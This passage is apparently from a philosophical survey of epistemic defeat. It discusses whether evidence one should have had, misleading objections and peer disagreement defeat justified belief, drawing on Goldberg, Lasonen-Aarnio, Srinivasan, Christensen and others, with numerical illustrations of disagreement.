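Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that Goldberg's view lets problematic social norms affect what people are justified in believing. Suppose everyone in a village expects patients to consult an astrologer before they believe a doctor, and nobody has ever seriously questioned the custom. The custom meets all of Goldberg's conditions for legitimacy, but he offers them only as necessary conditions, so he can add another to exclude the astrologer. A reliabilist would probably add that consulting the source must tend to make people's beliefs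 more accurate. But if that condition determines which missing evidence counts against a belief, it is less clear why anyone must also expect the believer to consult the source.

### Careless inquiry and justified belief

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman can grant that Jackie was careless but deny that her belief is unjustified. They hold that whether a belief is justified at a given time depends on whether it fits the evidence the person has then, and Jackie's evidence at the checkout supports the belief that they need only apples. Her failure to look at the refrigerator explains why she has no better evidence, but it doesn't change what her evidence supports. In their 1985 paper they wrote, "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

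Goldberg replies that people criticise Jackie's belief as well as her conduct. Jill thinks that Jackie had no right to believe what she did. An evidentialist might agree with Jill for a different reason, which is that Jackie knows the list often changes within three days. But that reason doesn't apply to Minh, who has good evidence that nothing has changed.

Matheson tries to accommodate the criticism within evidentialism. He calls a belief robustly justified if it fits the person's evidence and she has gathered that evidence responsibly. Jackie's belief is flawed because it isn't robustly justified, but it still has the ordinary justification that knowledge requires. To show that knowledge doesn't require robust justification, he describes Sally, who avoids all news of a football match so that she can watch it later. When a malicious friend blurts out the score, Sally knows it, even though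 she had been avoiding the evidence.

The example shows that a person can know something without inquiring responsibly. But Goldberg can agree that Sally knows the score, because any evidence she avoided would have confirmed it. His claim is about people who would have found evidence against their beliefs if they had inquired responsibly.

Matheson gives a better counterexample, about a lawyer named Lenny. Based on the evidence he has, Lenny believes his clients are liable. They expect him to have studied the relevant law, but he hasn't. If he had, he would have found overwhelming evidence that they aren't liable. The clients leave a message dismissing him, then call again and tell the receptionist to ignore it. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief is unjustified while he is their lawyer, becomes justified when they dismiss him, and becomes unjustified again after the second call, though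 Lenny hears about neither call.

An externalist can't object merely because Lenny is unaware of the calls, since she already thinks that facts outside a person's awareness affect justification. But she usually means facts about how well the person's beliefs track the truth. The calls don't affect how well Lenny's do, because they change neither the law nor his knowledge of it.

In another of Matheson's cases, Edith, an editor, has never seen a manuscript without errors. Before reading a new one, she reports that it needs changes, although her employer expects her to read it first. The manuscript is in fact flawless. Under Goldberg's condition, her belief is unjustified, even when she mentions it to a neighbour who expects nothing of her. Yet her inference is about as reliable as any inference from experience. A reliabilist should say that she did her job badly and had a justified but false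 belief.

Matheson also asks what Jackie should believe on Goldberg's account. If she isn't justified in believing that they need only apples, she should presumably suspend judgment, but she has no evidence that would lead her to do so. Goldberg could answer that she should look at the list. That is good advice before she leaves for the shop, but it doesn't settle what she should believe once she is there.

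### Does missing evidence take away knowledge?

Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, argues that Goldberg's limits are too strict. On a common view, evidence justifies a belief to the extent that it makes the belief probable. Suppose this morning's forecast makes rain 80 per cent likely, and an update you haven't read would lower that to 30. Given the evidence you have, the right figure is still 80. Goldberg's second limit would put it at 30 before you read the update, so reading it would make no further difference. Goldberg could say that justification drops part of the way while the update is unread and the rest afterwards, but Benton points out that he would have to say how far. Benton allows that Goldberg could also deny that justification is a matter of probability.

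In Benton's main example, you are at the pub with Blake when a text arrives. You know that it is about where Blake is but haven't read it, and it says that he is at the park. Even if you should have read it, you still know that he is at the pub, because he is sitting with you. If Blake isn't with you and you have only a note saying that he was heading to the pub, the unread text may well count against your belief that he is there. Benton infers that whether missing evidence defeats a belief can depend on whether the person knows. If so, defeat can't help explain why people sometimes fail to know.

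The first half of the example doesn't refute Goldberg. His second limit on your justification is how justified you would be if you read the text and responded rationally. With Blake in front of you, the rational response is to conclude that your friend is mistaken, so reading the text wouldn't make your belief less justified, and failing to read it doesn't either. The charge of circularity is harder to assess, but the two situations differ in more than whether you know. Seeing Blake at your table is a far more reliable guide to where he is than a note about his plans, and a reliabilist can use that difference without mentioning knowledge.

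Benton also describes a teacher who miscounts her class but correctly infers that she has made enough handouts. She should have known the right number, yet she seems to know that there are enough. Goldberg can agree, provided that the correct count would also have supported her conclusion.

In *Against normative defeat* (2021), Nottelmann rejects normative defeat altogether, whether philosophers explain it by breached obligations or by malfunctioning minds. He argues that, given plausible assumptions about psychology and knowledge, it would be stranger than its defenders recognise. He thinks the supposed examples are better understood as cases of lucky or undeserved knowledge or justification. "Undeserved" fits the physicist well, since he would keep his justification only because vanity stopped him from listening.

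Madison says something similar about Donald, distinguishing luck in having the evidence you have from luck in being right on that evidence. You are lucky not to have opened the letters from San Francisco, but given Donald's own word and the trip to the airport, you are not right by accident. Madison is therefore inclined to say that you know where Donald is. The physicist isn't lucky in this way, because his colleague's objection is devastating. The only question about him is whether a belief he has protected from criticism is justified.

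### Must reflective people have reflected?

Philosophers sometimes distinguish animal knowledge, which does not require any view about how good one's beliefs are, from reflective knowledge, which does. In their 2020 work on defeat, Goldberg and Jonathan Matheson argue that people capable of reflection can't have merely animal knowledge. Melis (2023) sets out their argument in *Normative Defeaters and the Alleged Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge*.

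It relies on what they call the Reflection Condition, which a belief meets when, from the person's own perspective, it is no accident that her method produced a true belief. If a reflective person's belief fails this condition, they say, she ought to doubt the belief, and so has a normative defeater in Lackey's sense even if she never thinks about it. With that defeater, she doesn't have even animal knowledge. They also assume that merely animal knowledge always fails the condition. It follows that reflective people can't have merely animal knowledge.

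Melis accepts that failing the condition defeats knowledge but rejects the assumption. His character Cristiano believes that he has two hands and has never considered scepticism. Cristiano meets the condition because he could reply sensibly if someone asked him about scepticism. But nobody has asked, and he hasn't reflected, so Melis calls his knowledge merely animal. On this view, a person's perspective on her beliefs doesn't make her knowledge reflective until she uses it. That seems right, since it would be odd to call knowledge reflective when the knower hasn't reflected.

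Melis's other examples help show what a person can be answerable for. Jake believes a conspiracy theory from an obscure web forum. He is capable of realising that such forums are unreliable, so he has a defeater. Nora drinks a coffee that contains a hallucinogenic drug. Nobody noticed the drug going in, and no investigation would reveal it. Melis concludes that Nora has no defeater, although her perception is now unreliable. This limit is stricter than Goldberg's, because Goldberg thinks a nursery worker should have known where a child was even when the worker had no way to find out.

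A reliabilist should be wary of the premise that Melis grants. The expert bird-watcher may never have gathered grounds for trusting her identifications, but that doesn't give her grounds for distrusting them, so on Graham and Lyons's account she has no defeater. Requiring every reflective adult to have a favourable perspective on each of her methods would bring back the access requirement.

### An evidentialist alternative

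Graf agrees with Goldberg that the physicist's belief is unjustified, but rejects strict liability. He compares the physicist with Michael, who believes that people taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. Michael learned this at school, seems to remember confirming it as a child, and has checked it in his old biology book. A quick web search would have shown him that this is a common misconception. Graf thinks Michael's belief is justified because he took reasonable care.

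Sarah, by contrast, believes a story in a tabloid without checking whether the paper is reliable, which it isn't. Luckily, the columnist who wrote the story is exceptionally reliable. All the relevant evidence, including what Sarah lacks, therefore supports her belief, but Graf calls it unjustified because she was careless. His proposed condition makes care a matter of evidence:

A person's belief is undefeated if and only if she has higher-order evidence that all the relevant evidence, on balance, supports it, and she properly bases the belief partly on that higher-order evidence.

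Michael has such evidence and uses it, but Sarah doesn't. Minh, who asked a trusted colleague whether the law had changed, would apparently also meet the condition. The condition therefore avoids the harshest consequence of Goldberg's view. But it may be too lenient in the case of a physicist whose paper three referees had praised before his talk. He would have strong evidence that the relevant evidence favours his theory, and could rely on it while ignoring the colleague in front of him.

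The condition also requires higher-order evidence, not just the absence of defeaters. Graf stresses that this evidence need not be conscious or accessible, so children and animals can have it. But an infant who sees a dog would still need some state that supports a claim about all the relevant evidence, and it isn't obvious what that state would be. A reliabilist who holds that the infant's eyesight is enough has no reason to add this requirement.

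### Objectors nobody looked for

Disagreement that a person never heard is one kind of missing evidence. Even Goldberg can agree that most such disagreement does not count against the chemist's belief, because nobody is entitled to expect her to consult every chemist in the world.

Suppose a chemist's laboratory requires a second chemist to check each figure, and she skips the check. Under Goldberg's condition, her belief in the figure is unjustified if the second chemist would have disagreed and shown her a fault in the calibration, but it stays justified if the second chemist would have agreed, although she was equally careless. In both cases, Conee and Feldman would call her careless but her belief justified, provided that it fits the evidence she has.

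What she knows about the check matters too. If she knows that the second chemist corrects one figure in three, she already has a good reason to be less confident in an unchecked figure, but if she knows that he corrects one in five hundred, she has almost none. Her reason comes from evidence she has, the record of past disagreements, and doesn't depend on what he would have said this time.

A reliabilist can also ask how often unchecked figures are right. If one in five hundred is wrong, the chemist's method is excellent even without the check, and she can be justified despite breaking the rule. If one in three is wrong, her method is poor without the check, whether or not she knows the error rate. The same test would apply to a language model that could have searched for contrary evidence and didn't.

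On this approach, a person loses justification by failing to look for objectors when she already has reason to expect good objections, or when avoiding them makes her way of holding beliefs unreliable. The physicist probably loses justification for the second reason. An astronomer who throws away unread letters claiming that the earth is flat keeps hers, because reading them would hardly ever correct a mistake. If one such letter contained a sound objection to her latest paper, she would have missed something important, but her belief would be as well justified as before the letter arrived.

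## Could a reliably formed belief survive an objection untouched?

The astronomer kept her justification without reading the letters. Some externalists go further and hold that a person can hear a persuasive but misleading objection, understand it, dismiss it for no good reason, and still know what she knew before. Lasonen Aarnio (2010) gives the argument that shaped this debate in *Unreasonable knowledge*, and Baker-Hytch and Benton add to it. Nottelmann, by contrast, rejected only normative defeat.

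These philosophers write mainly about knowledge, and the case against defeat is harder to make for justification. What a person knows is true, so any evidence against it is misleading. But a justified belief can be false, and the evidence against it may then be good. The stubborn man who believes a forecast of rain while he looks out at a dry street never knew that it was raining, so he is no problem for someone who denies only that knowledge can be defeated. Someone who also denies that justification can be defeated must either call him justified or hold, as Timothy Williamson does, that only true beliefs are justified.

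### Suzy keeps her belief

Lasonen Aarnio starts from the simple theory that knowledge is belief that is safe from error. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a relevantly similar false belief. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but not a safe one, since she could easily have looked at another moment and been wrong.

Her main example is Suzy, who is in nearly the same position as Consuela. Suzy keeps believing that an object is red after a trustworthy authority tells her, falsely, that a red light is shining on it. She knew the colour at first, so her belief was safe then. The question is what could have made it unsafe.

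Lasonen Aarnio distinguishes keeping a belief from forming it again. If you see rain in the morning, forget about it, and look out again at noon, you use the same method twice and form your belief on a new basis. If you simply keep your morning belief, you go through no new process. Suppose Suzy simply keeps her belief after the authority speaks. Her first look is no more likely to have misled her than it was before. Keeping the belief adds no risk either, provided she could not easily have switched to believing that the object is some other colour. She might easily have suspended judgment instead, but then she would have had no false belief about the colour, and safety requires only that she could not easily have had one.

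Lasonen Aarnio concedes that some beliefs become unsafe because of the proviso. Consuela's informant told her that the vase was white. If she came close to believing him, she could easily have formed a false belief about its colour, so she may no longer know that it is red. If she dismissed him without a thought, she still knows that it is red. This is awkward for the theory, because it means that a person can lose knowledge by hesitating over an objection when she would have kept that knowledge by ignoring it.

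An opponent could reply that the authority's remark forces Suzy to form her belief again, with no safe way left to do so. Perhaps her old method was to trust her eyesight only when she had no evidence against it. Lasonen Aarnio agrees that people often use methods like this, but argues that they must have others too, since they sometimes keep beliefs despite such evidence.

Perhaps, then, Suzy's new method is to trust her eyes despite good evidence that they are misleading her. People who do that are often wrong, but a generally bad method can be safe on a particular occasion. Lasonen Aarnio compares it to a faulty barometer that is accurate only at low air pressure. If its owner uses it only at high altitudes, where the pressure could not easily be anything but low, her readings could not easily be wrong. Similarly, Suzy's method is safe in a room where there could not easily have been a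 red light.

The barometer example is less useful to a process reliabilist, who asks how often a type of process succeeds, not whether it could easily have failed this time. If the relevant type is trusting one's eyes despite a reliable warning, it has a poor success rate, even if the light in Suzy's room happens to be good. The first half of the argument still applies, though. If Suzy merely keeps a belief that sight produced, and ignoring the warning isn't a separate process, process reliabilism gives no reason to think her belief has become less reliable.

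### One condition after another

Baker-Hytch and Benton argue that none of the leading accounts of what knowledge requires explains why misleading evidence should take knowledge away.

They begin with internalists who say that a defeater lowers the probability of a belief on the person's evidence. A visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt and comes to know that they are red. An employee then tells her that red lights are shining on them. Does her evidence include the fact that the widgets are red, or only that they look red?

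If her evidence includes the fact that they are red, the probability that they are red, given her evidence, is 1. The employee's remark can't lower that probability while the fact remains part of her evidence. This follows from Williamson's view that a person's evidence is everything she knows.

If her evidence is only that the widgets look red, the remark can lower the probability. But Baker-Hytch and Benton then doubt that she could have known the colour in the first place. Compare the claim that the widgets are red with the rival claim that they merely look red:

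> Pr(they look red | they are not red but look red) = 1 ≥ Pr(they look red | they are red)

According to a standard principle, evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. So the widgets' red appearance never favours the hypothesis that they are red over the hypothesis that they merely look red.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Suppose that before the visitor looks, the chance that the widgets are red is 20 per cent, and the chance that they merely look red is 0.1 per cent. If red widgets always look red, then once she sees them, they are 200 times as likely to be red as to merely look red. Their looking red didn't favour either hypothesis, but it was far more probable to begin with that they were red. Baker-Hytch and Benton reply that if a high enough probability is enough for knowledge, a person can learn something that lowers the probability and still know.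 A believer in defeat can accept that, since she need not think that every piece of contrary evidence destroys knowledge.

Baker-Hytch and Benton then consider externalist conditions. On one proposal, similar to the Typing Defence, the objection changes the method by which the person holds her belief. They reply that even if ignoring the objection counts as part of the new method, that method may still be excellent, because seeing things in good light while disregarding warnings about the light is about as reliable as seeing them in good light.

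Another version describes the method as the believer sees it. Tom watches a carnival procession go past his window, and his friend Lisa tells him, falsely, that she put LSD in his tea. Tom believes her, so he now thinks he is relying on an unreliable method, drugged eyesight. But this version also implies that a woman knows it is raining if she mistakes an equally reliable video of the rain for the view from a window. Baker-Hytch and Benton suspect that people who like this approach would deny this. The approach also works only because Tom believes Lisa. If he had dismissed her claim, as Consuela dismissed her informant's, he would still think he was relying on ordinary eyesight.

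John Hawthorne suggested changing which cases count as similar when judging safety. Suppose you do a sum on a good calculator, and Devious Dave tells you that it gives wrong answers half the time. The similar cases may then include those in which someone says this and is right. Baker-Hytch and Benton object that similar experiences would then have to matter more than similar causes in deciding which cases are similar. Suppose someone sees the Northern Lights with normal vision, and a neuroscientist then tells her that she is hallucinating. To explain how she loses knowledge, Hawthorne has to treat real hallucinations as similar to normal sight. But brains in vats also have experiences just like ours, so this threatens everything we know by perception. Luzon and Roth, whose own account in *Reliabilism and Defeat* gives experience a large role, answer that such sceptical scenarios are very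 unlikely compared with being correctly told that your calculator is faulty, so they hardly affect the share of similar beliefs that are true.

The remaining conditions take less time:

- Goldman's ARP implies that nothing defeats the belief of a factory visitor who would go on calling a widget red even after he accepted what a worker told him about the red lights.
- Plantinga holds that a properly functioning mind drops a belief when it meets a defeater. But it isn't clear what makes dropping the belief proper. If it is proper because most people do it, ignoring warnings would be proper if most people turned out to ignore them.
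- Ernest Sosa takes knowledge to be belief that is true because it is competent. Evidence that a performance was incompetent doesn't make it so. An impersonator can be doing an excellent job while hecklers shout that it is nothing like the man.

The survey was published in 2015, before the warrant and reasons accounts and Luzon and Roth's global standard. It shows that defeat is hard to derive from a single condition designed for something else, but leaves open whether a theory with a second standard could do better.

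### Why the stubborn believer still seems to be at fault

Anyone who says that Suzy still knows has to explain why most people think she doesn't. Lasonen Aarnio's explanation distinguishes a good method from one that is good to adopt. Anyone who succeeds in following the rule "believe what you see to be so, even when you have evidence that your senses are misleading you" forms a true belief, since you can't see that something is red unless it is red. But human beings can't adopt this rule without also becoming disposed to believe what they only seem to see, even when they have such evidence. Since the evidence is often right, that disposition leads to many false beliefs.

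Lasonen-Aarnio calls people reasonable when they manage their beliefs by policies that, in normal circumstances, tend to produce knowledge without too many false beliefs. Reasonable people revise their beliefs when they hear good objections. Suzy, who does not revise hers, is unreasonable and open to criticism, but she still knows. Lasonen-Aarnio compares her to a mountaineer who reaches a summit on Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back very late. Perhaps only a daredevil could have climbed that route, but it was still a foolish way to climb.

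She thinks we confuse being unreasonable with not knowing because, in ordinary cases, people know things by being reasonable. Whether someone was reasonable is therefore a good rough guide to whether they know. We may also be reluctant to credit Suzy with knowledge because praising her would encourage others to do as she did, and most of them would end up with false beliefs.

Baker-Hytch and Benton propose a different account of the fault, based on two norms. The first is to believe something only if one knows it. Anyone who tries to follow it must also follow the second, which is to stop believing something if one comes to think that one doesn't know it. They compare a driver who runs a red light because a tree hides it. He has broken the rule to stop at red lights, but he is less to blame because he was prepared to stop for any red light he saw. A person who knows something but has come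 to think that she doesn't is in the opposite position. If she keeps believing it, she breaks the second norm but not the first.

This explanation doesn't cover the people it most needs to cover. Alice refuses to believe the optometrist and Consuela disregards her informant, so neither comes to think that she lacks knowledge, and neither violates the second norm. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept that someone who dismisses an objection as irrelevant doesn't violate it, though she may be showing the bad habit that Lasonen Aarnio describes. The chemist violates the norm if she believes her colleague but can't stop believing her result. If she dismisses his objection, Baker-Hytch and Benton have to rely on Lasonen Aarnio's explanation instead.

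Luzon and Roth raise a different objection. If the deniers can define both reliability and reasonableness, they can define justification as the combination of the two, which would match people's judgments better than reliability alone. Lasonen Aarnio rejects a similar proposal about knowledge. She thinks we need to assess how well things went on one occasion separately from how well a person generally does, and that few achievements require both. An archer can hit a target skilfully even though the arrow needed a gust of wind to reach it. But that example shows only that skill sometimes needs help from the surroundings, not that someone can succeed in the relevant way with no skill at all, which is closer to what she claims for Suzy.

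Luzon and Roth have their own reason not to adopt the combination they suggest. Someone with poor intellectual habits can form a justified belief, just as a person who is rarely kind can be right to do a kind thing. If so, bad general habits alone can't make a belief lose its justification. Something about holding this particular belief in the face of this evidence has to explain the loss.

### Red a thousand times

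Williamson's urn case, which Luzon and Roth call Miracle Draw, is the hardest case for those who deny that a reliably formed belief can be defeated. A woman sees that an urn contains a red ball and a black ball. She then draws red a thousand times in a row, but still believes, correctly, that the black ball is in the urn.

If there is one ball of each colour, the chance of a thousand reds in a row is one in 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>301</sup>. If she misjudged the colours and both balls are red, the chance is 1. Suppose a clear look into an urn misleads people in this way one time in a million. The odds were then a million to one before the draws that the urn held a black ball, and afterwards they are about 10<sup>295</sup> to one that it doesn't. No realistic degree of confidence in her eyesight could outweigh the draws.

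Someone who denies defeat can reject the calculation's first step, which treats the believer's look as fallible evidence about the balls. On Williamson's view of evidence, if she knows that there is a black ball, that fact is part of her evidence and has a probability of 1, however unlikely the draws were. Nor do the draws suggest that her eyes failed in some particular way. Lasonen Aarnio, whose version has ten thousand draws, uses this point against a rival explanation of our intuitions, on which we confuse cases where someone doesn't know with cases where, on her evidence, she probably doesn't know. That might explain our reaction to Suzy, because a red light would make her true belief a matter of luck. But the draws suggest that the belief about the black ball is false, not that it would be true only by luck.

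Suppose that the woman does still know. She can then reason as follows:

1. There is a black ball in the urn.
2. A thousand red draws are very strong evidence that there isn't.
3. So the draws are misleading.

She knows the first premise, on this view, and the second is elementary probability. It seems she can come to know the conclusion just by inferring it, without looking into the urn again. She could do the same after another thousand red draws. Luzon and Roth credit this objection to Fraser and call such reasoning unacceptable "bootstrapping", because she uses a belief to discredit the evidence that ought to test it.

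It is sometimes legitimate to use what one knows to reject contrary evidence. Baker-Hytch and Benton mention someone sitting in front of a fan heater when another person tells her that she is cold. She can reasonably conclude that he is wrong, because she feels the heat and his word counts for very little against that. So the objection must be that the woman at the urn can't do this when the contrary evidence is so much stronger than the evidence she started with.

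Lasonen Aarnio could reply that the woman knows the draws are misleading but is still unreasonable, because anyone disposed to reason like her would reason the same way after misjudging the colours. This reply is consistent, but it makes knowledge much less useful. If the woman knows that there is a black ball and that the draws are misleading, she seems to have no reason to look into the urn again. Yet she plainly should look again, and it would be reckless to bet her house on the black ball without doing so.

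Luzon and Roth's second argument concerns evidence that people already have when they form a belief. People can't attend to all their evidence at once, so they have to select from it. If strong evidence that arrives later can't defeat a belief, strong evidence the person already had shouldn't count against it either. A person could then attend only to the evidence for a conclusion, ignore a great deal of evidence against it, and still be justified.

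Suppose a doctor has read four results from a test that is right nine times in ten, whether or not the patient is ill. One result is positive and three are negative. She remembers them all, but thinks only of the positive one and concludes that the patient is ill. If illness and health were equally likely before the tests, and the errors are independent, the four results together make it 81 times as likely that the patient is healthy. Her belief is unjustified, even though she formed it by trusting a good test.

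Someone who denies defeat can answer that picking out favourable evidence is itself an unreliable process. That answer works if the doctor picked out the positive result because she wanted to find an illness, but not if it came to mind only because it was on top of the file. Then no bias affected her belief, and she just left out the other three results. The argument is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it is aimed at those who say that justification can't be defeated. Someone who denies only the defeat of knowledge need not say that the doctor is justified. Since the patient is probably healthy, she probably has a false belief, which can't be knowledge.

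### Nour's dinner

Denying defeat might be justified despite these problems if it protected something valuable. Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) gives the best examples of what it could protect. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is polite and generous, and everyone laughs and talks. Yet Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't remember anything he did that would show it, and says that she "just knows". In fact he is racist, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. She is reliably right about such things, but doesn't know that she has this ability or how it works.

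Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified and that Nour would lose knowledge by giving it up. Srinivasan points out that Nour is in much the same position as Norman the clairvoyant, since neither can find any grounds for the belief by reflection. Internalists who use Norman against externalism therefore need to explain why Nour is different. Some externalists can treat the two differently, because Nour's ability presumably came from experience and so could count as one of Lyons's primal systems, while Norman's power could not.

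If reliability is enough for knowledge, people can know things about how others treat them without a theory that explains how they know. Srinivasan thinks this matters especially where false beliefs help keep a group oppressed, because members of that group may see what others miss long before they can defend it in argument. She agrees that Nour would be better off if she understood her own sensitivity, but Nour doesn't need that understanding in order to know.

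The externalist also has to accept the reverse case. Srinivasan imagines a woman whose evening is exactly like Nour's from the inside, but whose host is only socially awkward, and holds that this woman's belief is unjustified. "Trust your sense of these things" would therefore be good advice for Nour and bad advice for the other woman, and neither can tell by reflection which situation she is in.

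Nobody disagrees with Nour. Her case suggests that a person can keep a reliable belief when she can't answer "How do you know?", as the expert bird-watcher can. The question shows that she lacks an explanation, as she did when she formed the belief. It isn't evidence that her host is innocent or that she tends to misjudge people. So her case gives no reason to think a belief would survive an objection that does supply such evidence.

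In another of Srinivasan's examples, Charles, a working-class man, is a new fellow of an Oxford college. One colleague is surprised that someone from a state school is so well spoken, and others call him "Chavvy Charles" behind his back. Charles concludes that the college is classist. The Master, who says he is also from a working-class family, assures him that these incidents are harmless fun and that he is being oversensitive. Charles has had good reason to trust the Master's judgment and can't explain why the Master would be wrong, but he dismisses the assurance. Srinivasan thinks that Charles still knows the college is classist. She compares him to Mary, who sees a red sculpture and ignores a gallery assistant's false claim that a hidden red light is shining on it. Most people think that Mary's belief loses its justification, and Srinivasan argues that either both beliefs survive or neither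 does.

The two cases are less alike than she suggests. Charles has the remarks and the nickname to go on, and the Master only offers another interpretation of them. An internalist could say that Charles's evidence still supports his belief after the Master has spoken. Mary has only the sculpture's appearance to go on, and a red light would make that worthless as evidence of its colour.

A reliabilist who believes in defeat can also agree with Srinivasan about Charles. If heads of such colleges usually deny classism whether or not it exists, believing them on this subject is not a reliable process, and the Master's assurance gives Charles no warrant to doubt himself. This fits Srinivasan's description of a college where false beliefs about class are widespread. The argument requires describing the process narrowly, as believing people like the Master about classism, rather than broadly, as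 believing people one has no grounds to distrust. Srinivasan also grants that Charles's dogmatism could lead him to ignore good evidence elsewhere, and that her psychological account of why readers side with him doesn't by itself support externalism.

Suppose Nour's friend had told her on the way home that she was wrong about his father. If the friend is as good as she is at noticing racism, his disagreement is evidence that she has misjudged this time. If he rarely notices it, he would probably have told her the same thing even if his father were racist, so his disagreement is weak evidence. Nour may have no way of knowing how good he is at noticing racism.

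## When does another person's disagreement defeat a reliably formed belief?

The friend's disagreement should trouble Nour only if he is more likely to object when she is wrong than when she is right. The same condition applies to anyone's disagreement, and it is easy to illustrate with numbers when two people split a restaurant bill.

### Forty-three dollars or forty-five

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen gives a detailed version of the usual example, in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. Grundmann uses a version of the case in *Doubts about philosophy* and calls the friends Paul and Paula. When they have disagreed in the past, a calculator has shown each of them right about equally often, and tonight neither is tired or drunk. Paula gets $43 and Paul gets $45. Christensen observes that even philosophers who usually favour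 standing firm in a disagreement admit that Paula should become much less confident in her answer and end up about as confident in $45 as in $43.

Counting answers shows why. Suppose that a fraction *a* of Paula's answers are correct. Suppose also that people object to a fraction *r* of her correct answers and a fraction *w* of her wrong ones. Then, out of all her answers, a fraction *ar* are correct and draw an objection, and a fraction (1 − *a*)*w* are wrong and draw one. Her accuracy given an objection is the correct share of the answers that draw objections:

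> accuracy given an objection = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct (*a* = 0.9). The rates are illustrations, not measurements of real people.

| Who objects | *r* | *w* | Correct answers that draw an objection | Wrong answers that draw an objection | Accuracy given an objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A critic who mostly catches mistakes | 5% | 40% | 45 | 40 | 0.53 |
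| A grumbler who objects to right and wrong answers almost alike | 20% | 24% | 180 | 24 | 0.88 |
| A peer who answers a yes-or-no question independently and is also 90% accurate | 10% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

The peer's accuracy determines how often he disagrees with correct and wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, he disagrees with a correct answer only when he is wrong, and with a wrong answer only when he is right.

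Accuracy given an objection falls below one half only if *ar* is smaller than (1 − *a*)*w*. Dividing both sides by *r*(1 − *a*) gives:

> *w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer is correct before anyone objects. For someone who is right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so an objector must be more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a correct one. The critic's ratio is 8, the grumbler's is 1.2, and the peer's is exactly 9. If only 60 per cent of the answers were correct, any ratio above 1.5 would be enough.

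Unlike a yes-or-no question, a restaurant bill has many possible wrong answers. If Paula is wrong, Paul will almost certainly disagree with her, because even if he is wrong too, he will probably have reached a different number. That puts *w* close to 1 and the accuracy of each at 0.47, as with the conflicting thermometer readings on Mars. In the remaining cases both are wrong. So Paula has no reason to switch to $45 either.

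A belief can lose its justification before its accuracy drops to one half. Goldman set no threshold, but Grundmann stipulates, for simplicity, that a reliable method must yield more than 70 per cent true beliefs. If that figure applies to answers that have drawn an objection, the grumbler's objection doesn't defeat Paula's belief, but the critic's does, even though the belief is still slightly more likely to be true than false. For someone who starts at 90 per cent accuracy, an objection lowers it below 70 per cent when *w*/*r* exceeds about 3.9.

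Additional objectors matter only to the extent that they judge independently. If two independent peers both reject Paula's answer to a yes-or-no question, its accuracy falls to 0.1, but it stays at 0.5 if one of them is only repeating the other. Grundmann makes the same point about support, arguing that someone with 98 independent peers on her side needn't worry about one who dissents.

### Paula checks with a calculator

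Not every disagreement between peers should lower confidence this much. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. More precisely, when someone disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should match the confidence she would have had, setting aside her own reasoning on the question, that she would be right if they disagreed in circumstances like these. Suppose Paula knows that Paul can't think straight in hot weather, and would have put the chance that he is the mistaken one at 80 per cent if they disagreed on a hot day. When they do disagree on a hot day, she should be 80 per cent confident that he is mistaken.

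Elga uses this to explain an example of Christensen's in which one diner calculates $28 for a modest meal and the other calculates $280. The diner with $28 finds the other answer absurd. Before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer seemed absurd to her, so she can keep her answer. If her friend finds $28 just as absurd, and he has been right in about half of such disputes, she should again consider them equally likely to be right.

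Christensen describes a diner who works out her share on paper, checks it, then redoes it several ways on a good calculator, getting $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says the answer is $45. Most people think she should barely lower her confidence. Christensen agrees, and explains this by what could have caused the disagreement. If the two had done the sum in their heads, the likely cause would be an ordinary slip, and neither could rule out having made one. After so much checking, an ordinary slip is very unlikely, which leaves stranger explanations. One of them may be joking, lying, drugged or having a psychotic episode. The diner can rule out most of these for herself but not for her friend.

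The formula gives the same result. Suppose only one answer in 100,000 is wrong after so much checking, and one friend in 1,000 will announce a false answer as a joke. Then *w* is about 1 and *r* is about 0.001. Her friend is a thousand times as likely to contradict her if she is wrong, but when he does, she is still right about 99 per cent of the time, because the odds in her favour started at 99,999 to 1.

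Lackey calls what the diner knows about her own condition "personal information" and gives it a larger role. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, reads Lackey as holding that a belief always withstands a peer's disagreement if the believer has very high justified confidence in it and knows more about her own state than about the peer's. People nearly always know more about their own state, so on this reading disagreement would hardly ever defeat a belief held with such confidence.

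Besong objects with a new version of the Tom Grabit story. Keith sees a man he recognises as his student Tom steal a library book, and when he calls out Tom's name, the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom has an identical twin and had told him he would be at a distant conference that day. Keith is very confident and knows that he is sober and alert, but it would be dogmatic of him to ignore Terence. Personal information helps only against the kinds of error it can rule out, and being sober doesn't help anyone tell identical twins apart.

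Bergmann's weaker version adds the condition that the most rational response in the circumstances is to think the other person mistaken. Besong objects that Bergmann doesn't explain when that response is the most rational one, which is what we want to know. A reliabilist can at least say that it depends on how often people in Keith's position, having heard what he has heard, have identified the right man.

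In the discussion that follows Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Diego Machuca raises another doubt about personal information, which is that both parties have it. Each can say that she knows herself to be sober and sincere, and each can see that the other might say the same, so their positions look symmetrical even from the inside. Two sincere diners who had both checked carefully would indeed reason alike, and at least one would be wrong. But such pairs are much rarer than pairs in which someone is joking, so a sincere diner who concludes that her friend is joking will usually be right.

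### The stranger at the back of the hall

The rates discussed so far are facts about who objects to what, and the hearer may not know them. Grundmann's example tests whether those facts are enough. A historian presents a lucid interpretation of some events. A man nobody knows then says he has thought hard about the matter and doubts her interpretation, but gives no reasons. Grundmann finds it highly counterintuitive that she should have to suspend judgment.

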